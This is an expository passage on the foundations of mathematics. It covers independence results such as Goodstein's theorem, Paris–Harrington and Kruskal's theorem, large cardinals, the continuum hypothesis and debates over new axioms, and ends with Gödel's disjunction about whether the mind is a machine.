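A proof in one theory shows only that this theory is strong enough, not that a weaker one would fail. To reduce the requirement to ZFC, one could trace which universes the proof uses and try to replace them with smaller sets. Reducing it to PA would mean doing for this proof what McLarty and Macintyre have begun to do for Wiles's. This could be a lot of work, since the proof appears to draw on much of the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, according to a first assessment by the mathematician Terence Tao, summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

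Reverse mathematics cannot give a lower limit on the axioms needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Any true arithmetical sentence holds in the structure that has only computable sets, and WKL₀'s axiom about trees is false there. So the Riemann hypothesis, which can be stated as an arithmetical sentence, does not, if true, imply that axiom or any stronger one in the table. Showing that PA, for example, cannot prove the hypothesis would require a different method.

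### Does mathematics have one theory?

There is a good case that one formal theory can capture the proofs mathematicians accept. Nearly all published mathematics seems to fit in ZFC, and adding universes covers the literature that assumes them. Set theorists who use much stronger axioms often state their results as conditionals, such as "if there is a measurable cardinal, then …", which ZFC proves. The proofs in all the systems in the table translate into Mizar's set theory. Any finite collection of proofs fits in some formal theory, since one can combine their axioms, but it is remarkable that a short list of axioms, nearly all of them about a century old, has been enough for so much new mathematics.

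However, mathematicians do not treat this theory as the definition of a correct proof. Number theorists used universes for decades without first settling whether ZFC was enough, and the Lean community certified the Riemann hypothesis in a theory stronger than ZFC without asking for a proof in ZFC. Constructive mathematicians reject some of ZFC's logic but agree with other mathematicians on a large body of theorems. If someone found a contradiction in ZFC, mathematicians would almost certainly repair the axioms and keep the theorems about prime numbers. They would have good reason to, because reverse mathematics shows that much of ordinary mathematics needs only a small part of ZFC.

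Both observations are compatible with the incompleteness theorems. Even if a single formal theory contains every proof that mathematicians have accepted so far, it may not contain every proof they would accept. Anyone who considers Lean's theory sound, for example, should also accept that it is consistent, which Lean cannot prove. Mathematicians extended ZFC in this way when they began using universes, which added an assumption that implies Con(ZFC). They did this because it was convenient for geometry, not to overcome incompleteness.

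## Theorems that need stronger axioms, and how new axioms are justified

Gödel's method produces undecidable sentences about proofs and programs, but incompleteness also affects ordinary mathematical questions. Logicians have since found theorems about numbers, colorings and trees that PA and even much stronger theories cannot prove, and questions about sets of real numbers that ZFC cannot decide. Answering these questions requires new axioms, and set theorists disagree about what would justify one.

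### Goodstein's theorem

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of numbers always reach 0. To find the number that follows 266, for example, write 266 as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written this way:

266 = 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2.

Then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. The result has 39 digits. For the next step, write this number with powers of 3, replace every 3 with 4, and subtract 1. The base goes up by 1 at every step. The sequence from 3 is much shorter:

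| Base | Number | Written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column replaces the base with ω to give an ordinal. Changing the base from 3 to 4 leaves the ordinal the same, because both bases become ω, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. The ordinals therefore decrease at every step. A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, so every sequence of numbers eventually reaches 0.

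The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. The ordinals for 4 and 26 are ω^ω and ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, since 4 = 2² and 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. The numbers grow because the base grows, even though the ordinals fall. To count the steps to 0, let x be the base plus 1. When the last digit is 0, the next step subtracts 1 from a multiple of the new base, which leaves the largest possible last digit. By the time that digit has counted down to 0, x has doubled. Using up one square of the base takes x doublings, which turn x into x·2ˣ. The first step from 4 gives 3³ − 1, or 3·3² − 1, so there are three squares to use up. Since the first base is 2, x starts at 3, then becomes 24, 402,653,184, and finally 3·2^402,653,211. The sequence reaches 0 after 3·2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with 121,210,695 digits.

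For any particular starting number, the statement that its Goodstein sequence reaches 0 is a true Σ1 sentence, so even Q proves it. But Kirby and Paris showed in *Accessible independence results for Peano arithmetic* (1982) that PA does not prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. The usual proof uses ordinals arbitrarily close to ε₀, and PA does not prove transfinite induction up to ε₀. This alone does not rule out a different proof in PA, but the length of the sequences does, because as the starting number increases it eventually exceeds every computable function that PA proves total.

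Let f₂(x) be x·2ˣ, and let f₃(x) be the result of applying f₂ to x, x times in a row. Define f₄ from f₃ in the same way, and so on. Let f_ω(x) be f_x(x), and continue like this through the ordinals below ε₀. For each of these functions, PA proves that some program computes it and halts on every input. Any function for which PA proves this is eventually smaller than one in the series. The Goodstein sequence from 4 takes f₃(3) − 3 steps. Sequences from larger numbers correspond to functions further along in the series, and *Goodstein's function* (Caicedo 2007) works out the exact relationship. The starting numbers 2², 2^(2²) and so on correspond to ordinals that approach ε₀, so the length of the sequences outgrows every function in the series. PA therefore cannot prove that all Goodstein sequences end.

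Goodstein's theorem is equivalent in PA to the 1-consistency of PA. PA proves that, for every starting number, there is a PA proof that its Goodstein sequence reaches 0. If PA is 1-consistent, these Σ1 theorems are true, and Goodstein's theorem follows. The converse is harder to prove. Since 1-consistency implies consistency, a PA proof of Goodstein's theorem would also yield a PA proof of Con(PA).

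Kirby and Paris gave a second example, a game in which Hercules cuts heads off a tree-shaped hydra. After the nth cut, the hydra grows n copies of the damaged part. Hercules always wins, but PA does not prove even that every computable strategy wins. Buchholz, in *An independence result for (Π¹₁-CA) + BI*, adds labels to the hydra and gets a statement unprovable in a theory stronger than any of the five main systems of reverse mathematics.

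### Colorings and trees

In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a statement about colorings that is unprovable in Peano arithmetic. The finite version of Ramsey's theorem is that for any e, c and k there is a number N such that, however one colors the e-element subsets of {1, …, N} with c colors, some set of at least k of these numbers has all its e-element subsets the same color. Paris and Harrington added the condition that the size of this set must be at least its smallest member. For example, {3, 7, 8, 20} meets the condition and {5, 6, 9} does not.

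The proof of their version uses infinite sets. Suppose that for some e, c and k, no N is large enough. Then every N has a "bad" coloring, one without a suitable set. The bad colorings form an infinite tree, in which each coloring of the e-element subsets of {1, …, N} has finitely many extensions to N + 1. Such a tree has an infinite path, which colors all e-element sets of positive numbers. By the infinite version of Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite set whose e-element subsets all have the same color. Enough of its first members form a suitable set, which contradicts the assumption that every coloring on the path is bad. PA proves the Paris–Harrington statement for each particular e, but not for every e at once. Like Goodstein's theorem, the general statement is equivalent in PA to PA's 1-consistency.

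A theorem about trees needs much stronger axioms. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree fits into a later one. One tree fits into another if one can match its points with points of the other while preserving which points lie above which and where branches meet. Friedman found a finite form, which states that for every k there is an n such that, in any sequence of n trees in which the ith tree has at most k + i points, some tree fits into a later one.

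ATR₀, whose ordinal is Γ₀, proves neither Kruskal's theorem nor Friedman's finite form of it. One can assign an ordinal to each finite tree so that every ordinal below Γ₀ is used and no tree fits into one with a smaller ordinal. An infinite descending sequence of ordinals below Γ₀ would then give an infinite sequence of trees in which none fits into a later one. Kruskal's theorem therefore implies that no such descending sequence exists, and ATR₀ cannot prove this. Friedman's finite form requires a more careful version of the argument. Someone who accepts only predicative reasoning therefore cannot prove the finite form, a general statement about finite trees, even though a program could confirm it for any particular k. Π¹₁-CA₀ proves both versions.

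### Large cardinals

ZFC proves all of these theorems. Statements that it does not prove often follow from large cardinal axioms. Most of the stronger ones assert that there is an elementary embedding, a function j from one structure to another that preserves the truth of every formula. If a formula is true of x in the first structure, it is true of j(x) in the second. Let V be the universe of all sets. Let V₀ be the empty set, let V_α₊₁ contain all subsets of V_α, and at limit ordinals combine the earlier stages. The table lists some axioms in order of increasing strength:

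| Axiom | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Measurable cardinal κ | V has an elementary embedding into a class M, and κ is the first ordinal that it moves |
| Woodin cardinal δ | There are many such embeddings, where M agrees with V as far as any given function on the ordinals below δ requires |
| Supercompact cardinal κ | For any length λ, there is such an embedding where M contains every sequence of length λ of its own members |
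| Extendible cardinal κ | For every α above κ, V_α has an embedding into some V_β that first moves κ, to an ordinal above α |
| I3 | Some V_λ has an embedding into itself |
| I0 | L(V_λ₊₁), the class of sets constructible from V_λ₊₁, has an embedding into itself that moves some ordinal below λ |
| Reinhardt's axiom | V has an embedding into itself |

William Reinhardt's 1968 thesis proposed an axiom stating that there is an elementary embedding of the universe of sets into itself that moves at least one set. He offered it as the strongest axiom of all, but Kenneth Kunen soon showed that it contradicts the axiom of choice.

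Even a measurable cardinal rules out V = L, the statement that every set is constructible. Suppose V = L, and let κ be the smallest measurable cardinal, with an embedding j into M. M contains all the ordinals and therefore all constructible sets, so M = V. The embedding preserves truth, so j(κ) is the smallest measurable cardinal in M, and therefore in V. But j(κ) is larger than κ, which is a contradiction.

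### Which sets of real numbers have a length

Measure extends the idea of length from intervals to more complicated sets of real numbers. A set is measurable if it differs from a Borel set only by a set that intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover. The axiom of choice implies that some sets are not measurable, but the usual examples have no explicit definition. Projective sets, by contrast, are built from Borel sets in finitely many steps, each of which either takes a complement or projects a set in the plane or in space onto fewer dimensions.

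In 1925 the mathematician Nikolai Luzin predicted that nobody would ever know whether all projective sets are measurable. If ZFC is consistent with an inaccessible cardinal, it does not settle the question. If V = L, some projective set is not measurable, but Robert Solovay constructed a model of ZFC in which all of them are measurable. Donald Martin and John Steel proved in the 1980s that if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, then projective determinacy holds, which extends Borel determinacy to games whose winning set is projective. Projective determinacy implies, by an argument that uses a game, that every projective set is measurable.

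Let A be a projective set of numbers between 0 and 1, and let ε be a small positive number. Player 1 chooses the binary digits of a number in A, one at a time. After the nth digit, player 2 chooses finitely many intervals of total length less than ε/4ⁿ and wins if any of the intervals contains player 1's number. There are two cases:

- If player 2 has a winning strategy, consider the strategy's response to each of the 2ⁿ possible ways to choose the first n digits. These responses cover A, and their total length is less than ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + …, which is ε.
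- If player 1 has a winning strategy, the numbers it produces form a measurable subset of A with positive length.

Let B be a Borel subset of A with the greatest possible length. Then A \ B has no measurable subset of positive length, so player 2 has a winning strategy in the game for A \ B for every ε. Intervals of arbitrarily small total length can therefore cover A \ B, so A is measurable.

### The continuum hypothesis

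Georg Cantor conjectured that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. In ZFC, this conjecture, called the continuum hypothesis, means that there are ℵ₁ real numbers, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable size. Gödel showed that the hypothesis is true in the constructible universe, so ZFC cannot refute it if ZFC is consistent. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that, under the same assumption, ZFC cannot prove it either.

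Cohen's method, forcing, adds new sets to a model of ZFC. To add many new real numbers, one uses conditions that each specify finitely many digits of finitely many of the new numbers. A suitable collection of conditions determines all the digits, and the resulting model can have ℵ₂ real numbers, where ℵ₂ is the next size after ℵ₁, which makes the continuum hypothesis false. Other conditions add a function that matches the real numbers with ℵ₁, which makes the hypothesis true.

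Large cardinals do not prevent this. In both cases, the set of conditions is far smaller than a measurable cardinal κ, so an embedding that first moves κ leaves that set essentially unchanged, and one can extend the embedding to the new sets. So κ is still measurable in the new universe, whether the hypothesis is true or false there. Azriel Levy and Solovay proved this in 1967. According to Lücke and Poveda's *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026), Joel David Hamkins extended their work to Woodin and supercompact cardinals, among others. By contrast, if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals and a measurable cardinal above them, forcing with a set of conditions smaller than all of them cannot change the truth of any statement about projective sets.

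### How set theorists argue for an axiom

In a 1947 article on the continuum problem, which he expanded in 1964, Gödel proposed looking for new axioms. He thought that the continuum hypothesis must be true or false, and that its independence from ZFC would show only that the axioms do not describe sets completely. He distinguished two kinds of reasons for accepting an axiom.

**The concept of set.** An axiom may spell out what people already mean by a set. On the usual conception, sets form in stages, the V_α, which continue as far as possible. This suggests that no description should single out the whole universe, so anything true of the universe should also be true of some stage. The universe satisfies the replacement axioms in their strongest form, so some stage should too, which gives an inaccessible cardinal. But according to an analysis by the philosopher Peter Koellner, the known principles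 of this kind are either inconsistent or too weak to rule out V = L, so they do not justify even a measurable cardinal.

Structural reflection, a different principle, goes further. It asserts that for any definable collection of structures of the same type, there is a stage V_α such that, for every structure B in the collection, some structure A in both the collection and V_α can be elementarily embedded in B. Versions of this principle are equivalent to large cardinal axioms of many strengths (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke 2024, *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture*). It is less clear whether the principle follows from the concept of set, since the idea of forming sets in stages doesn't involve embeddings.

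**Consequences.** Gödel also thought that an axiom could earn acceptance the way a physical theory does, by solving problems and having consequences that can be checked independently. For example, in 1970 Martin used a measurable cardinal to prove determinacy for a class of games that includes all Borel games, and five years later he proved the Borel case in ZFC alone. The case of this kind for Woodin cardinals is stronger. They answer the classical questions about projective sets, and Hugh Woodin proved a partial converse: projective determinacy implies that, for each n, there is a model of ZFC with n Woodin cardinals.

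Attractive consequences can also conflict with accepted axioms. Frontier's *The ABCD hypothesis* (2026) describes a rule for comparing infinite sizes proposed by William Chan of TU Wien: there are at most as many functions from α to β as from γ to δ exactly when α ≤ γ and β ≤ δ. The axiom of choice contradicts this rule by implying that there are just as many functions from the natural numbers to ℵ₁ as from the natural numbers to themselves. Chan therefore works with the axiom of determinacy, which says that one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game on natural numbers, and which also contradicts choice. Set theorists who accept choice can still use determinacy to describe L(ℝ), the sets constructible from the real numbers, because large cardinals imply that it is true there.

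### The order of strength

Set theorists also defend new axioms by citing how theories compare in strength. Call a theory S at least as strong as T if PA proves Con(S) → Con(T). One can use the diagonal lemma to construct two theories neither of which is at least as strong as the other. But when set theorists compare theories that they study for other reasons, one nearly always turns out to be at least as strong as the other, and they use large cardinal axioms to measure that strength.

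Theories that disagree about sets can still agree about Π1 sentences of arithmetic. If S contains PA and proves Con(T), then S also proves every Π1 theorem of T, by the argument behind Hilbert's plan to justify strong theories by weak ones. For example, ZFC with a measurable cardinal contradicts ZFC + V = L, but it proves that theory consistent and therefore proves all of its Π1 theorems.

Hamkins argued in 2022 that the ordering partly reflects which theories people choose to call natural. He gave examples of incomparable theories whose axioms come from a "cautious" list, which stops if a certain kind of contradiction turns up. Feferman's description of PA's axioms used a similar idea. Defenders of the ordering can reply that nobody uses such a list except to study consistency, but this reply depends on a notion of naturalness that nobody has defined.

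Recent work on exacting cardinals raises a different problem. Aguilera and colleagues defined them by weakening a principle that contradicts the axiom of choice. A cardinal λ is exacting if, for every ζ above λ, there is a set X with these properties:

- X is part of V_ζ, contains λ and all members of V_λ, and agrees with V_ζ about every formula.
- There is an elementary embedding of X into V_ζ that leaves λ in place but moves some ordinal below it.

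Using X instead of all of V_ζ avoids Kunen's contradiction. If the embedding's restriction to V_λ is also a member of X, λ is ultraexacting.

A set is in HOD if it, its members, their members and so on are all definable from ordinals. All earlier large cardinal axioms that are consistent with choice are also compatible with V = HOD, but exacting cardinals are not. The axioms I3, I2 and I0 increase in strength. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (Aguilera, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) shows that an exacting cardinal is stronger than I3 and weaker than I2, and that an ultraexacting cardinal has the same strength as I0.

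However, the strength of a combination of axioms cannot be inferred from the strength of each. Adding a measurable cardinal to a much stronger axiom usually makes little difference, but ZFC with an ultraexacting cardinal below a measurable one proves the consistency of ZFC with an unlimited supply of I0 embeddings. Two ultraexacting cardinals are also much stronger than two I0 cardinals, although one ultraexacting cardinal has the same strength as one I0 cardinal. These results do not produce two incomparable theories, so they do not disrupt the ordering of theories by strength.

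### Woodin's program

Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, HOD is either very close to V or very far from it. In the close case, every singular cardinal above the extendible one is also singular in HOD. A singular cardinal is an infinite size that can be reached by combining fewer than that many sets, each of smaller size. Woodin's HOD Conjecture is that ZFC with an extendible cardinal proves that HOD is close to V. The conjecture is connected to his search for an axiom called V = Ultimate-L, which would describe the universe almost as completely as V = L does while still allowing very large cardinals. The axiom would imply the continuum hypothesis.

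Exacting cardinals are singular in V but not in HOD, so an exacting cardinal above an extendible one would mean that HOD is far from V. If ZFC is consistent with such a pair of cardinals, the HOD Conjecture is false, and so is a weak form of Woodin's conjecture about Ultimate-L. Lücke and Poveda report that it is still open whether ZFC rules out the pair. The pair would imply that there is a model of ZFC with exacting cardinals above every ordinal. Lücke and Poveda derived the existence of such a model from I2 alone, which is modest evidence that the pair is consistent.

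The HOD Conjecture asserts that a certain proof exists, so it is a Σ1 sentence, and if it is true, someone could confirm it by finding the proof. If it is false, its negation is a consistency statement about a strong theory, and by the second incompleteness theorem, one can prove it only from even stronger assumptions. Aguilera and colleagues note that set theorists do not agree on whether the assumptions proposed so far are consistent.

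### One universe or many

Like Gödel, Woodin thinks that the continuum hypothesis has a definite answer. Around 2000 he favored an axiom called (*), which implies that there are ℵ₂ real numbers and so that the hypothesis is false. He later turned to Ultimate-L, which implies that it is true. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that (*) follows from a strong form of Martin's Maximum, a principle which roughly means that many objects that forcing could add already exist. So fruitful axioms now support opposite answers. Those who believe in one universe of sets can reply that questions about projective sets also looked hopeless for decades before large cardinals settled them.

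Hamkins thinks there are many universes of sets, and that the continuum hypothesis is already settled, because set theorists know in detail how it can be true in some universes and false in others. He thinks no new axiom could persuade them that only one kind is real, since they have worked extensively in both. *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (Hamkins, 2026) argues that mathematicians might have adopted the hypothesis as a basic axiom if history had gone differently. If they had made the infinitesimals of Newton and Leibniz rigorous early on, they would have wanted a unique number system containing them, and the continuum hypothesis guarantees that the standard construction gives only one.

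The main objection is that this view is hard to confine to infinite sets. There are also models of PA + ¬Con(PA), but few people conclude that the consistency of PA is a matter of choosing a universe. Hamkins largely accepts this consequence and holds that even the natural numbers of one universe may look non-standard from another. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that a given program either halts or does not.

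The philosopher Penelope Maddy argues that set theorists should choose axioms that serve the aims of set theory, and that they can do this without first settling what sets really are. These aims include providing a single setting for all of mathematics and allowing as many kinds of structure as possible. They count against V = L, which excludes measurable cardinals, because set theorists who accept measurable cardinals can still study L as a part of the universe of sets. But the aims may not select one answer. Martin's Maximum provides more objects of some kinds, while V = Ultimate-L would provide a more complete description. Maddy can accept that some questions may stay open until mathematical practice favors one side.

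Feferman doubted that mathematics needs new axioms. He argued that theories no stronger than PA are enough for nearly all the mathematics used in science, and he considered the continuum hypothesis too vague to have an answer, because the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers is not definite. Borel determinacy and Kruskal's theorem show that some natural theorems need more than PA, but both are provable in ZFC. Friedman poses a more serious challenge with statements about finite objects or rational numbers that are provable only with large cardinals. Feferman replied that logicians devised these statements to require large cardinals, and that accepting one requires believing only that a theory with large cardinals is 1-consistent, not that large cardinals exist.

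That belief still needs support, and no weaker theory can prove it. People who think the axioms are true have a reason to hold it. Others have to rely on set theorists' decades of work with large cardinals, which has not produced a contradiction. This kind of work can expose an inconsistent axiom, as it did when Kunen refuted Reinhardt's axiom within a few years.

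## Gödel's claim that the mind is no machine or some problems are unsolvable

Mathematicians have repeatedly accepted axioms that their earlier theories could not prove. Some program might still list everything they could ever prove, including the consequences of every axiom they would ever accept. Gödel discussed this possibility in his Gibbs Lecture to the American Mathematical Society, given at Brown University on 26 December 1951 and first published in 1995. He concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are arithmetical problems that no human proof could ever settle. He called this either-or claim a "mathematically established fact".

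### The argument

The argument compares three sets of arithmetical sentences:

- F contains the sentences that a given formal theory proves. The theory must include PA.
- K contains the sentences that an idealized mathematician could prove.
- T contains the true sentences. (In earlier sections, T stood for a theory.)

The idealized mathematician has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. Without this idealization the question would be trivial, because people will prove only finitely many theorems, and a program can list any finite set. The argument assumes that K contains only truths, includes the theorems of PA, and contains every arithmetical sentence that follows logically from its members. Mechanism is the thesis that some program lists K, which means that K is the set of theorems of some formal theory.

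If F contains only truths, Con(F) is true but F does not prove it, so no formal theory proves all the arithmetical truths and nothing else. Gödel called T "objective" mathematics and K "subjective" mathematics, and warned that he had so far said nothing about K.

If the idealized mathematician can prove that F is sound, K contains more than F. Whenever F contains a sentence A, the mathematician can check a proof of A and conclude from F's soundness that A is true, so K contains everything in F. A sound theory does not prove 0 = 1, so the mathematician can also prove Con(F), which is not in F. Gödel remarked that people contradict themselves if they claim to see with mathematical certainty that certain axioms and rules are correct and also believe that these contain all of mathematics.

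This does not show that K differs from every F. K could be the output of a theory whose soundness the mathematician cannot prove. Gödel said the mind would then be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and this inability would wrongly look like inexhaustibility.

Suppose, then, that K is some formal theory F. K contains only truths, so F is sound and Con(F) is true. K does not contain Con(F), because F does not, and it does not contain ¬Con(F), because that sentence is false. Con(F) is therefore absolutely undecidable, meaning that no humanly possible proof could settle it in any theory. So either mechanism is false or there are absolutely undecidable statements, which is Gödel's disjunction.

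Both could be the case. K might go beyond every program and still leave some truths out.

Con(F) is a Π1 sentence. A theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 shows that every Π1 sentence is equivalent to the statement that a certain polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has no solution in whole numbers. Questions about solving such equations are called Diophantine problems, and Gödel already had a similar result in 1951 for a slightly more complicated kind of Diophantine problem. So if mechanism is true, some problem in elementary number theory is beyond all human proof.

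Nobody could ever prove that a particular Π1 sentence A is absolutely undecidable. If A were false, a calculation would refute it, so a proof that A is absolutely undecidable would also show that A is true. A would then have been proved, so it would not be absolutely undecidable.

### What Gödel thought followed

Gödel thought that both halves of the disjunction were opposed to materialism. He argued that if the mind is not a machine, its workings cannot be reduced to those of the brain, which appears to be a finite machine made of neurons. He also argued that if there are absolutely undecidable statements, mathematics is not merely a human creation, because creators know all the properties of what they create.

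Avron (2020) points out in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses* that Gödel's inference about the brain needs the extra assumption that a program could reproduce whatever any physical machine, including a brain, produces. Turing and Church gave strong reasons to believe that programs can carry out every step-by-step method of calculation, but those reasons do not establish this claim about physics. Also, K describes a mathematician with unlimited memory, which no brain has.

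Gödel considered one objection to the inference about creation, which is that people build machines whose behavior they cannot fully predict. He replied that they build machines from existing material, and if mathematics is similar, its material exists independently of us. But people can also lay down rules without any material and still not know all the consequences. The undecidable statement in the argument is that a certain program never finds a contradiction. Anyone who accepts that this statement is true or false, whether or not anyone can prove it, accepts one kind of fact that people did not choose, but need not accept that numbers or sets exist. Wrigley similarly finds that the incompleteness theorems give only very limited support to Gödel's view that mathematical objects exist independently of us, because the most prominent rival views do not make the claims that the theorems refute.

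### Axioms for what a mathematician can prove

F and T have exact definitions, but K does not. In the 1980s the logicians Stewart Shapiro and William Reinhardt proposed treating K the way geometry treats points, by stating axioms for it without defining it. The result is epistemic arithmetic, or EA. Its language adds to that of PA a symbol K that can be put in front of any formula, so that KA means that the idealized mathematician can prove A. EA has the axioms of PA, with induction for all formulas of the larger language, and these four kinds of axiom:

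1. KA, if A is a truth of logic.
2. If K(A → B) and KA, then KB.
3. If KA, then A.
4. If KA, then KKA.

In addition, K holds of every axiom.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, stresses how much these axioms idealize the mathematician. According to axiom 1, the mathematician knows every truth of logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Axiom 2 means the mathematician never fails to draw a conclusion, however long the chain of reasoning. Axiom 3 rules out mistakes. Axiom 4 means the mathematician can always recognize what can be proved. Koellner accepts these idealizations for the sake of argument, since the stronger K is, the easier it should be to show that K exceeds every program.

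K has to be a symbol placed in front of formulas, not a property of their Gödel numbers. If it were a property, written K(x), the diagonal lemma would give a sentence D provably equivalent to ¬K(⌜D⌝). By axiom 3, K(⌜D⌝) implies D, which implies ¬K(⌜D⌝). Hence ¬K(⌜D⌝) is provable, and so is D. The mathematician knows all the axioms in this proof, so K(⌜D⌝) is also true, which contradicts ¬K(⌜D⌝). The diagonal lemma does not apply if K can only be placed in front of a formula.

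This restriction is a problem because Gödel's disjunction is about all sentences at once. The extended theory EAT therefore adds a truth predicate that follows Tarski's rules, for example that the negation of a sentence is true exactly if the sentence is not. The predicate applies only to sentences that do not contain it, which avoids the liar paradox. EAT can then express "the mathematician can prove the sentence with code x" as "the sentence formed by putting K in front of the sentence with code x is true". Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction, and Koellner concludes that Gödel was in this sense right to call it a mathematically established fact.

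### Three versions of mechanism

Reinhardt distinguished three claims. Let F₀, F₁, F₂, … be the outputs of all formal theories, listed in an order that a program can generate.

| Claim | In symbols | Together with EAT |
|---|---|---|
| Some program lists K | ∃e (K = F_e) | Consistent (Reinhardt 1985) |
| The mathematician can prove that some program lists K | K ∃e (K = F_e) | Consistent (Carlson 2000) |
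| There is a particular program that the mathematician can prove lists K | ∃e K(K = F_e) | Inconsistent (Reinhardt 1985) |

The last two claims differ only in the order of "K" ("known") and "∃e" ("some"). It is easy to prove that some digit occurs infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π, because there are infinitely many places and only ten digits, but the proof does not show which one. Similarly, the mathematician might be able to prove that some program lists K without being able to prove it of any particular program.

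EAT refutes the claim about a particular program using the reasoning behind Gödel's first theorem. Suppose the mathematician can prove that F_e is K. Because everything in K is true, the mathematician can then prove, for every arithmetical sentence A, that if A is in F_e, A is true. Let G be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "G is not in F_e". Since everything in F_e is true, G is true and not in F_e. The mathematician can follow this proof, so G is in K. But G is not in F_e, which contradicts the assumption that F_e is K.

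By contrast, a program may list K without contradicting the axioms. To see this, interpret KA as "EAT proves A, and A is true". This is a proper definition, because whether KA is true depends only on EAT's proofs and on the shorter sentence A. All the axioms are true under this interpretation:

- Truths of logic are provable and true, as axiom 1 requires.
- If A → B and A are both provable and true, so is B, as axiom 2 requires.
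- Axiom 3 holds because KA includes the condition that A is true.
- Axiom 4 holds because EAT proves KA whenever it proves A. It has K in front of each of its axioms, and axiom 2 carries K through each step of a proof.

Since the axioms are true, everything EAT proves is true. The condition "and A is true" is therefore redundant, and KA means that EAT proves A. A program can list EAT's theorems, so mechanism is true under this interpretation.

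This does not make mechanism plausible. Anyone who accepts EAT as sound should accept Con(EAT), which EAT does not prove, so a real mathematician could prove more than K contains under this interpretation. But adding Con(EAT) as an axiom would not help to refute mechanism. The same interpretation works for EAT with any list of true arithmetical axioms that a program can generate, so refuting mechanism would require new principles about K itself.

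The axioms also allow the opposite extreme, in which KA just means A. The axioms are then trivially true, K contains every arithmetical truth, and nothing is absolutely undecidable. A third interpretation starts from EAT together with all true Π1 sentences. No program can list the consequences of these, but by Tarski's theorem they do not include every arithmetical truth. So in this case mechanism is false and some statements are also absolutely undecidable. EAT therefore proves the disjunction but does not determine which half is true.

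It is much harder to show that the mathematician can consistently prove that some program lists K. We would have to add this claim to the theory as an axiom, but whether the axiom is true depends on what the theory proves once the axiom is added. Timothy Carlson found a construction that avoids this circularity, confirming a conjecture by Reinhardt.

These results make precise a possibility that Gödel had already raised with the logician Hao Wang. He said that a theorem-proving computer might be equivalent to mathematical intuition, but that people would then either not know exactly what its program was or not know that it worked correctly. Someone could even have the program's text without being able to prove that the program lists K. The result also concerns only mathematical proof. In the Gibbs lecture, Gödel said that brain physiology might one day establish with empirical certainty that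 the brain is a machine.

### Why Gödel believed that mechanism is false

According to the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, Gödel claimed as early as 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. He believed, for three main reasons, that mechanism is false and that no statement is absolutely undecidable.

Gödel pointed out that the sentences from his proofs are not absolutely undecidable, since people can always move to a higher system that settles them. PA does not prove Con(PA), but second-order arithmetic, which is about numbers and sets of numbers, does. Third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets, proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the pattern continues into set theory. This gives a reason to think that K exceeds each theory in the series, but not that it exceeds every theory. A program can list the theories in such a series, and someone who accepts them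 all needs a further reason to go beyond them.

Gödel also suggested that the statements he constructed are exactly as evident as the axioms they come from. This is convincing for Con(PA), but Wrigley argues that it holds only in special cases. The clearest exception is Turing's contrived series of theories, where seeing that a theory is consistent can be as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture, even for someone who accepts PA without hesitation.

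Gödel's deepest reason for rejecting absolutely undecidable questions was a belief about human reason. In a remark to Wang that Barcsák (2025) discusses in *The Ethics of Logic*, Gödel said that if such questions existed, human reason would be "utterly irrational", because it would ask questions it could not answer while insisting that only reason could answer them. Wrigley replies that nobody could recognize an example, so people would never ask a question they knew to be unanswerable. George Boolos, who wrote the introduction to the published lecture, asked why there should not be absolutely undecidable questions even in arithmetic. Gödel's remark demands that reason be able to answer the questions it asks, but does not show that it can.

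Gödel recognized that he had not proved his view. He told Wang that there would be "a clear proof that mind is not machine" if someone could resolve the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. One example is the contradiction that results from treating K as a property of Gödel numbers. EAT avoids that contradiction by limiting what one can say, but Gödel hoped for a theory that would allow free reasoning about truth and provability. Koellner later tried a theory whose truth predicate does apply to sentences that contain it. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen reports in a review that the disjunction is provable there too, but that there is little prospect of proving either half. Koellner suggests that, under some interpretations, both the claim that mechanism is false and the claim that there are absolutely undecidable statements may themselves be absolutely undecidable.

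### Recognizing ordinals and solving every problem

By Feferman's theorem, someone who could recognize every correct ordinal notation could prove every arithmetical truth. Wrigley (2022) argues in *Gödel's Disjunctive Argument* that Gödel's position presupposes that the idealized mathematician has such an ability. Wrigley also shows that the mathematician has it if and only if no arithmetical statement is absolutely undecidable.

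Franzén's procedure turns an arithmetical sentence A into a number that is a correct notation exactly if A is true, so a proof of A also shows that the number is a correct notation. This illustrates why a mathematician who could solve every problem could also recognize correct notations.

Repeated reflection therefore gives no independent support to Gödel's view. Someone who already believes, as Gödel did, that every problem of arithmetic is solvable can accept that the idealized mathematician has the ability, but anyone who doubts that every such problem is solvable has equal reason to doubt that the mathematician has it.

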